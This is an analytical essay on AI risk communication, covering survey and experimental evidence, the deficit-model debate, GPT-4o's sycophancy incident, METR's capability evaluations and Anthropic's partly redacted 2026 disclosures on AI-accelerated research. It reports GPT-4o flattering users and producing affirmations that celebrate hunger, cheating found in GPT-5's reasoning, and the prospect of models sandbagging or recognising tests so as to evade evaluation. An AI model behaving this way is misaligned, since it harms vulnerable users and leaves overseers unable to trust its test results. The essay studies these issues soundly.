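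*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies of how knowledge of AI relates to attitudes towards it. In one, by Lee and colleagues, people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. In the other, by Novozhilova and colleagues, people with more technical competence and familiarity with AI trusted it more. These findings are compatible, since a person can trust a system to do a job and still worry about the technology.

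The studies differ in too many ways to establish that tested knowledge makes people wary and self-rated knowledge makes them favourable. Tully's team asked about interest in using AI, and the Dutch researchers asked about automated decisions in hospitals. In the worldwide survey of attitudes to science, tested and self-assessed knowledge were both associated with more favourable views. To separate the effects, researchers would have to test people's knowledge, have them rate it themselves, and then ask them all the same questions about AI.

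### What experts see differently

If knowledge made people favour AI, one would expect experts to be more favourable than the public, and they are. Brauner and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who worked on AI. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100:

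| Average rating | AI academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The academics' overall verdict was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They gave risk less weight than the public did. When the researchers used perceived risk and benefit to predict each person's overall verdict, the coefficient for risk was −0.36 among the public and −0.20 among the academics. So a member of the public and an academic could agree about how risky something was but disagree about whether it was good.

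Differences other than knowledge could also explain part of the gap. The academics had a median age of 36.5, against 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 academics were men. The researchers recruited some of them through their own networks. The academics had also chosen to work in the field, and many may have become experts because they already liked AI.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, looked at values as another explanation. In spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate course in AI. On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did, and their support for its use was 1.17 points higher. The two groups supported government regulation almost equally, though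 the students were more likely to want "careful management" of AI.

The team then measured four values among the public: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Adding these to their model raised the share of variation it explained from 13% to 27% for how much people expected to benefit from AI personally, and from 11% to 26% for how much they expected society to benefit. Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the questions on scepticism included "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and agreeing with that is close to giving an opinion on AI. The model also didn't include a test of AI knowledge, so it can't show that values matter more than knowledge. But it does make it unlikely that people disagree about AI only because they have different information.

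*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, argues that knowledge alone does not explain why people support or resist AI. People tend to accept AI where it seems to help human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it seems to replace judgement or threaten civil liberties. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys and only 12.4% used survey experiments, so most of this research is poorly suited to telling cause from correlation.

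### What warnings do

Researchers can test whether information causes people to change their minds by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a study of chatbot health advice with 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual chatbot disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about general chatbot risks and others about risks specific to health. Some also read why these risks arise, for instance because chatbots generate text from probabilities. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations and answered questions about trust.

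People who had read the cards rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 on a five-point scale, against 3.13 for those who had seen only the disclaimer. The difference is 0.45 of a standard deviation, which means that about two-thirds of the disclaimer group trusted chatbots more than a typical card reader did. The health-specific cards reduced trust by 0.26 of a standard deviation more than the general ones. Explaining the causes of the risks had no clear effect.

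The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, though. Card readers rated their confidence at 3.85 and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.97, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many card readers wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

People's prior knowledge of AI affected how they responded to the cards. In the comparison group, those who scored lowest on a short test of AI knowledge trusted chatbots most and felt surest about when to rely on them, which agrees with the finding by Tully's team. The cards reduced trust most among low scorers, and only high scorers became more confident about when to use a chatbot. People's own ratings of their familiarity with AI made no difference to the effects, which suggests that self-ratings may be a poor measure of knowledge.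 The test was also a rough measure, because it had only two questions.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as correcting misplaced trust. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because they did not measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80 of every 100 right answers and 60 of every 100 wrong ones. After one warning they might accept 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so they would trust the AI less but be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After a better warning they might accept 75 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A questionnaire about trust would show a fall in both cases. Some people also drew conclusions that the cards were not meant to support. One participant took a privacy example to show that an AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records".

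The effect also depended on the task. For medical questions and for help with living with a condition, the cards shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards ordinary web searches by about 0.3 of a standard deviation each. They made no significant difference for emotional companionship, for which people preferred chatbots whatever they had read. People may care less about factual mistakes when they want company than when they are asking about a drug dose.

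Much less is known about how people respond when a developer admits that it is unsure. AI companies may be tempted to play down their uncertainty, as British officials did over mad-cow disease. Zhou's team cite earlier experiments in which telling users how certain an AI system was helped them to adjust their trust or reduced their overreliance on it. Those experiments dealt with uncertainty about a particular answer, which the user can often act on at once. A company's admission that it doesn't know whether its next model could escape human control is vaguer, and readers can do little about it personally, so the experiments are a weak guide to how the public would respond.

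Some people also object to warnings about human extinction because the warnings might distract the public from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part in three online experiments, and their concern about present problems remained high even after they read dramatic warnings. Hoes was suitably cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the study, advises readers to assume that such claims of distraction are generally false, but three experiments on one topic can't support a conclusion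 that broad. The experiments also used dramatic stories, which differ from technical findings. Still, fear of distracting people is now a poor reason for a developer to leave catastrophic risks out of what it tells the public.

### Advice from campaigners

Campaigners instead want information to make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise advocates on how to build public demand for AI regulation. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on the subject. The team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

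This method ranks messages against one another and does not show that any of them changed anybody's mind. Someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have to put some at the bottom. The paper mentions several polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in the foundation's survey were concerned about its effect on jobs. The questions differed, but the figures make it hard to argue that extinction did badly because nobody worries about it. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the whole score for mental health.

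The advice suits a campaign better than a risk report. The paper recommends vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The stories may be true and the harm terrible, but a campaigner who uses them this way is relying on a known error in how people judge risk. A regulator or developer who did the same would make the public's idea of the dangers less accurate.

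### Whether informed worry is a failure

On the evidence so far, claim 1 holds for AI. Knowledge does not reliably increase support, and in several studies the better informed were warier. Information can still make a difference, since Zhou's cards changed people's trust within a single session, but its content seems to matter more than its amount. The experiments tested warnings about health advice, stories about extinction and campaign messages. None showed people a developer's test results on biological weapons or loss of control and then measured what they thought, which is a large gap in the evidence. Applying claim 1 to that kind of disclosure is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

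Learning about AI may make people more worried, but that is not a reason to keep information from them. If someone learns that chatbots can sound convincing when they are wrong and then trusts them less with a medical question, the lesson has probably worked. It has failed only if its purpose was to win approval, and a teacher with that purpose would have a reason to leave out anything that might put people off.

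People can worry about AI without understanding it. Safety campaigners can make the deficit model's mistake as easily as companies can, and some signatories of the 2023 letter did. Campaigners who count alarm as success assume in advance that an informed person must be alarmed.

A regulator could instead test whether people's concern depends on the evidence. It might write two versions of a summary, one saying that a model's safeguards held up under attack and the other that they failed, and give each to a random half of a group of readers. If both halves were equally concerned, they would have learned little about the safeguards from the summary. If the readers told of the failure were clearly more concerned, they would have understood something important, whatever the average level of concern. They might still disagree about what to do, because people who accept the same estimate of a risk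 can weigh it differently, as the German public and the AI academics did.

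## What developers know, what users know and what nobody knows

A regulator can honestly summarize whether an AI model's safeguards held only if somebody knows whether they did. The deficit model assumes that somebody does, but according to the epistemic-asymmetry critique (Claim 2), the public knows more and experts know less than the deficit model implies. For AI, the critique holds for some questions and fails for others, depending on who can find out the answer.

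### Experts without certificates

Critics of the deficit model disagreed about how many people have expertise relevant to technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) accepted that accredited scientists are not the only ones who do. But they objected that the scholars who had shown this could not say where expertise stops, and so had no grounds for excluding anyone from a technical decision.

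Collins and Evans proposed dropping the term "lay expertise". A layman is by definition not an expert, so the term suggests that anyone can be an expert. They preferred "experience-based experts", meaning members of small groups who have a specialist skill from practice but no certificate for it. Experience alone is not enough. They pointed out that someone can have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, because anyone could do it just as well without practice.

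Collins and Evans drew on their own fieldwork among scientists to distinguish degrees of expertise. Sociologists who arrive in a physics laboratory have no expertise in physics. After a while, some acquire interactional expertise, enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists and analyse their work. Very few reach contributory expertise, enough to add something to the physics.

On this reading, the Cumbrian sheep farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, in some respects more than the ministry scientists had. The farmers did not need to learn radiation science, but the scientists needed enough interactional expertise in hill farming to learn from the farmers. If they lacked it, a go-between could have helped, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. The case therefore gives no reason to think that the public in general knew better than the scientists.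 Collins and Evans treat most scientists as members of the public too, since scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. By that rule, a famous chemist who warns about AI, or dismisses the warnings, has no more authority on the subject than any other citizen.

Collins and Evans gave the farmers too much credit when they said the farmers had long experience of sheep on "mildly radioactive grassland". Their reason was that the farms were near the Windscale-Sellafield plant. The farmers knew their sheep and their land, but they had no readings of the radioactivity. People can live beside a hazard for decades, or use a chatbot every day, without learning much about it.

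Wynne, who had debated Collins and Evans in 2003, replied in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008) that they and other critics had wrongly taken his main concern to be the extent of lay expertise. He thought that disagreements between the public and experts are often about what the issue is, and therefore about which questions need answering and which knowledge is relevant. If officials call a dispute about a new technology a "risk issue", they assume that people object only to the risk. Anyone who rejects the official risk estimate then looks ignorant, which brings back the deficit model.

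Collins and Evans gave citizens political rights in such decisions but wanted to keep these separate from the technical contribution of experts. Wynne objected that technical and political judgements come mixed together and that institutions then present the mixture as science. An AI developer's statement that its model "did not reach our threshold for dangerous capability" would be such a mixture. The developer's staff are the experts on the test result, but somebody also chose the threshold, and a reader can accept the result and still think the threshold is too high.

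Wynne is right that no count of who knows what can decide who should set the question. Once people have agreed on a question, though, it matters a great deal who can answer it, and here Collins and Evans are the better guides. The questions people ask about AI risk differ widely in this respect:

| Question | Who can know first | Why others can't |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot encourage people to make bad decisions? | Users | Developers can't foresee everything people will use it for |
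| How did the company train its next model, and how did the model do in internal tests? | The developer | They have no access to the model or the records |
| What is the highest plausible chance that a more capable model will escape human control? | Nobody yet | No one has a reliable way to measure it |

### The chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more disturbing example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness,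 and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI describes the rollout and its reversal in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

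OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

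OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to make the model sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to the score. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so these ratings probably weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy.

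Users' ratings helped to cause the fault, and users in the A/B test liked the result. But users also helped to expose it by describing in their own words what the model had said and why it was worrying. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, but not that the answer praised them for going hungry. The people most affected may be the least likely to complain, since someone who enjoys being called divine has little reason to report it. Some of the first warnings came from OpenAI's own testers, whose doubts the company set aside, much as British officials overlooked the ecologists who expected the contamination in Cumbria to last.

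Users have one clear advantage over any team of testers because there are so many more of them. If a fault affects one user in 100,000 each week, a week-long trial with 10,000 people would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one case, but about 5,000 of 500 million users would encounter it in the same week. With GPT-4o, though, people in the trial had already encountered the fault, so a bigger trial would not have helped unless OpenAI had measured something other than whether they liked the model.

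Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unreliable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them perfectly. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. It admitted that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year. It also concluded that its evals, the tests it runs on its models, "won't catch everything".

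Most of these users were not experts in Collins and Evans's sense. They are better described as witnesses, since anyone can notice gross flattery and 500 million people are not a small specialist group. But somebody who treats eating disorders, or has recovered from one, might see danger in a reply that a software engineer would take for a harmless pep talk. A developer who wants that kind of knowledge has to look for the people who have it, because averaging everyone's ratings hides it.

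### Failures that people see and miss

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study of what people notice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025 about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 scenarios, many of them adapted from real incidents. The scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, from made-up facts to the misuse of personal data, and eight AI experts checked that each scenario illustrated the intended one.

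About half of the participants read only the beginning of a scenario, for example that they were cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and had asked Waso for a recipe. They then described something that could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong (the recipe contained a cereal containing nuts) and judged how likely this was in real life. Both groups described a possible consequence.

When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of the answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, which is when a chatbot makes things up. Few mentioned malicious use, how companies collect data, or a company's failure to explain what its model can't do. People who did not use generative AI brought up data collection more often than people who did, and one non-user said the technology was built on theft.

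Participants' worries depended on the situation. The researchers had classed the nut recipe and a wrong answer to a trivia question as the same kind of failure, but participants associated the recipe with bodily injury and the trivia question with wasted time or false beliefs. One participant had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a friend with an allergy, because a mistake could be fatal. This is a sensible judgement about risk, and making it did not require knowing how the model works.

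Li and colleagues conclude that people are widely aware of failures they can see in a chatbot's answers, but often unaware of failures that come from how companies design and release the system. Their evidence is good for the first conclusion but weaker for the second, because the survey asked people to name something that could go wrong, and a person who named a false answer may also have known about the misuse of data. Most scenarios also cast participants as the user, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made participants less likely to think of misuse.

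The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Of the 960, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. People who have used chatbots less would probably recognise fewer of the chatbots' mistakes, though the answers from non-users suggest that they might say more about how companies get their data.

When asked who should deal with the possible harms of AI, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators, 46.7% named AI companies and only 11.6% named users. So although most participants considered themselves competent users, they did not expect users to find and fix the faults by themselves. Few mentioned researchers or auditors, who are best placed to look for the faults that users can't see.

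### What stays inside the company

ChatGPT's users could see that GPT-4o flattered them, but only OpenAI could trace the flattery to a change in training. The idea that ordinary people have knowledge the experts lack does not hold for questions like this. The Cumbrian farmers worked on the same land that the scientists were trying to understand, whereas ChatGPT users have no contact with a model that is still inside the company. Thousands of hours with the released model are a poor substitute, because the next one may have new abilities and faults.

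Scientific training does not solve the problem either. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, its expert researchers still depended on the company for information. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. Someone who saw only the final scores could not have checked for either. Collins and Evans's three levels of expertise don't capture this situation, because even a scientist at the highest level may not have access to the evidence.

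One example is how much work AI can do without help. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Outsiders can test released models on METR's tasks or similar ones, but a developer can also see how its models perform on its own staff's real work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on such work than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, adds that people disagree about what the difference means.

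Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference. He compared the companies' internal figures with the time horizons that outsiders would estimate from public benchmarks, using a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. The outside estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam infers that some influential forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. They may be, but the internal tasks were also messier than the benchmark tasks, so the two figures may measure different abilities. Either way, nobody outside the companies could have discovered the difference until the companies published their data. The outsiders knew about AI, and some had analysed the public evidence very carefully, but that evidence was unsuited to a question about real work.

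### Tests that no longer set a ceiling

Even full access would not answer some other questions. The most important is how likely a very capable AI system is to escape or override human control. A regulator would like an upper bound, a number that this probability almost certainly does not exceed. A developer could try to establish one by showing that the model cannot escape control or would not try.

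To show that a model lacks the ability to escape, a developer can give it the kinds of task that an escape would require and see whether it fails. This works as long as the tests are hard enough. If a model can't finish any task that takes a person more than an hour, it probably can't carry out a secret plan lasting a month. But once it passes nearly all the tests, the developer knows only that it is at least capable enough to pass them, and can't tell from the results how much more it can do.

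Evaluators have had trouble measuring how capable new models are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needed to build new ones as models improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that Claude Opus 4.6, then a new Anthropic model, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks, METR had few very long ones, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would need.

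Longer tasks are expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time (2 × 50 × 32) and could easily cost more than a million dollars before any model was tested. If models improve quickly, the new tasks may not stay hard for long.

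Statisticians and amateurs have also examined the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So researchers know how fast models are improving much better than they know how capable the models are. Even the rate is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

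A 50% time horizon is also a poor guide to rare events. If a model had a 1% chance of getting past a company's safeguards on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test designed to find what a model can do half the time could easily miss this ability.

By November 2026, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Yet Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, part of the difficulty is that a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, but there is no quick way to check whether a model has chosen a good direction for research. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own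 researchers score them. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with clearly below it a year earlier. Such scoring depends on the opinions of a few skilled people, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

Showing that a model would not try to escape control is harder still, because an unsafe model can score as well as a safe one if it recognises the test or has learned in training to do well on it. A model that did badly on purpose would also make the tests of its abilities worthless, so METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5's reasoning. That method works only if a model's written reasoning is a reasonably accurate record of what it is doing.

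Experts with inside access can remain uncertain too. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This question is closely tied to loss of control because faster progress leaves less time to notice problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the uncertain researchers had read it unredacted.

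### When the experts have no answer

On loss of control, the critique of the deficit model is stronger than its proponents claimed, because the model assumes that experts have an answer to pass on, and here they don't. In Cumbria, ecologists and farmers between them had much of the missing knowledge, but no such neglected group knows how to put an upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI. This also limits what developers can achieve by learning from the public.

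The accusation that experts know less than they let on needs separate evidence. A developer that admits it can't measure a risk has not pretended to know. The accusation would be fair if the developer wrote "we found no evidence that the model would resist human control" and let readers take this as evidence that the model wouldn't.

Collins and Evans describe how false certainty can arise without dishonesty. Scientists who work on a disputed question keep hearing objections from their colleagues, so they are slow to become certain. Other scientists hear about the work through conversations, journals and the media, which leave out most of the doubts, so they become certain sooner. Something similar could easily happen with AI test results. Cotra did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, but a journalist reporting it could leave out the range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and a minister might hear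 only that the model had passed.

Collins and Evans also point out that politicians often have to decide before scientists agree. If a government must decide whether to allow a more capable model while nobody can measure the danger, it is partly deciding how much unmeasured risk people should have to accept. Wynne's argument about who defines the issue is therefore stronger when the technical evidence is poor, because fewer facts limit the choice.

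A defender of the developers could reply that even if nobody knows the answer, the developers are far better informed than anyone else. They know what tests they ran, what went wrong in them and which safety methods they have tried. A doctor who can't tell a patient how long he will live still knows much more about the disease than the patient does. A regulator that had to rely on a guess about the next model would do better to ask the people who had tested it than a random sample of ChatGPT users. The reply is correct, and it shows that expert uncertainty doesn't make all opinions equally good.

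People can know more about a risk than everyone else and still not know enough to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety team had narrowed the yearly chance of a catastrophe to between 0.01% and 10%, while the public had no idea at all. The team would have learned a lot. But a government might accept a 0.01% risk and ban the technology at 10%, and the team couldn't tell the government which figure was closer to the truth.

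Developers also don't have an advantage on every part of the question. Whether people lose control of an AI system depends partly on whether tired staff ignore a warning, whether competitors cut corners and how quickly a government can act. Someone who has spent years studying industrial accidents may understand these things better than someone who trains models. Like the farmers, that person would be a specialist with relevant experience, and a developer could consult a dozen such specialists more easily than it could consult the public.

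Developers can teach people something even about a question that nobody can answer. They can explain what they tried to measure, why the measurement failed and what result would change their minds. The mental-models method could help them find out whether readers had understood. As in the deficit model, the expert would be supplying information that the public lacks, but the information would be about the limits of the expert's own knowledge. For example, someone who reads that a model's time horizon was "about 12 hours" learns more about the state of the science if they also read that it could have been 5 hours or 66.

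## When the public is uninformed because evidence is withheld

People sometimes do not know about a risk because the organisation that measured it has not told them what it found. In the deficit model, experts want to share what they know, so the model does not cover this case. Its critics came closer with mad-cow disease, since British officials did keep quiet about the chance that it could infect people, but the critics wrote mostly about experts who failed to listen. A frontier AI developer can know something important about its own models that nobody outside the company can find out. This happened in 2026 with Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

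### Why a factor of 2 mattered

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better model can help its developer build the next one sooner. If this effect became strong enough, models could improve faster than anyone could test them. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for such acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in effect since July 2026 sets two conditions:

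1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this an early warning threshold. A company that crosses it has reached a point it had told the public to watch for, though this doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

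Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that the company had changed the threshold since its previous report in February. METR (2026) had criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR also found the evidence too weak to show that the risk from automated research was very low. Part of that evidence came from a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but said that it would probably have disagreed from the report alone. By August Anthropic had better evidence, but the public saw little of it.

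### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which Anthropic let METR read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private figures, and thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

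The published wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, and Anthropic had some reason to think the true figure was lower still. But the wording would be just as true of a company moving at 1.1 times its old pace as of one moving at 1.97 times. At 1.97 times, a company makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in about 185 days (365 ÷ 1.97), under three days longer than at exactly 2, while at 1.1 times it needs 332 days.

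| What readers are told | Time needed for a year of earlier progress | What they would conclude about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anything from just over 6 months to nearly 12 | Anthropic has not reached it and may be a long way off |
| About 2 | About 6 months | Anthropic has reached it or soon will |
| Probably about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Probably about 6 months, but perhaps 9 or 4 | Anthropic is probably close to it, but could be well short of it or well past it |

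The last row uses the range that METR gave in November. It is the least convenient answer for a headline, but the only one that shows readers the evidence did not settle whether the company was above or below 2. Suppose the best estimate was 1.97 and such estimates typically miss by about 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic would presumably have put the chance lower, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. Even so, a reader who saw "not yet" would not have known that the answer was so uncertain.

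On 14 August, the day the report came out, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) spread the simple version, that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Readers waited 83 days for a second opinion, until METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the twofold threshold. If the pace of progress had in fact doubled, those twelve weeks produced roughly as much progress as twenty-four weeks would have before.

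In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed several things it could have kept to itself. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and revealed a model it had no plans to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind. His *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with volunteering alarming information, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". So Anthropic was not simply hiding bad news, but outside readers can't check whether it met that condition, and the report did leave out something important about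 the speed of research.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's other publication of 5 November was its own assessment of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try the models.

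Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| What METR estimated | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval); 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis |
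| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than others |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the benchmarks can show than the confidence interval, which allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with its overall judgement, which also relied on evidence other than benchmarks.

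News reports again left out the range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". By then the public had heard "not yet twice" from the company and "about twice" from the evaluator, and someone could easily have concluded that one of them was lying.

Part of the apparent conflict may come from comparing the current pace of progress with the past pace in one case and with the pace without AI in the other. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes progress only 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. A company could then truthfully say that AI has not doubled its speed, even though its models improve at double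 the old rate. That doubling could still meet Anthropic's threshold, which is measured against the past rate and requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The subjects it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR complained that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

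The redactions affected the two conditions in Anthropic's policy unequally. Outsiders can examine the AECI scores and argue about whether progress has doubled. But Cotra, who did not see the unredacted assessment, points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the present pace to AI are missing. Readers therefore have almost no way to test the percentage given for that condition.

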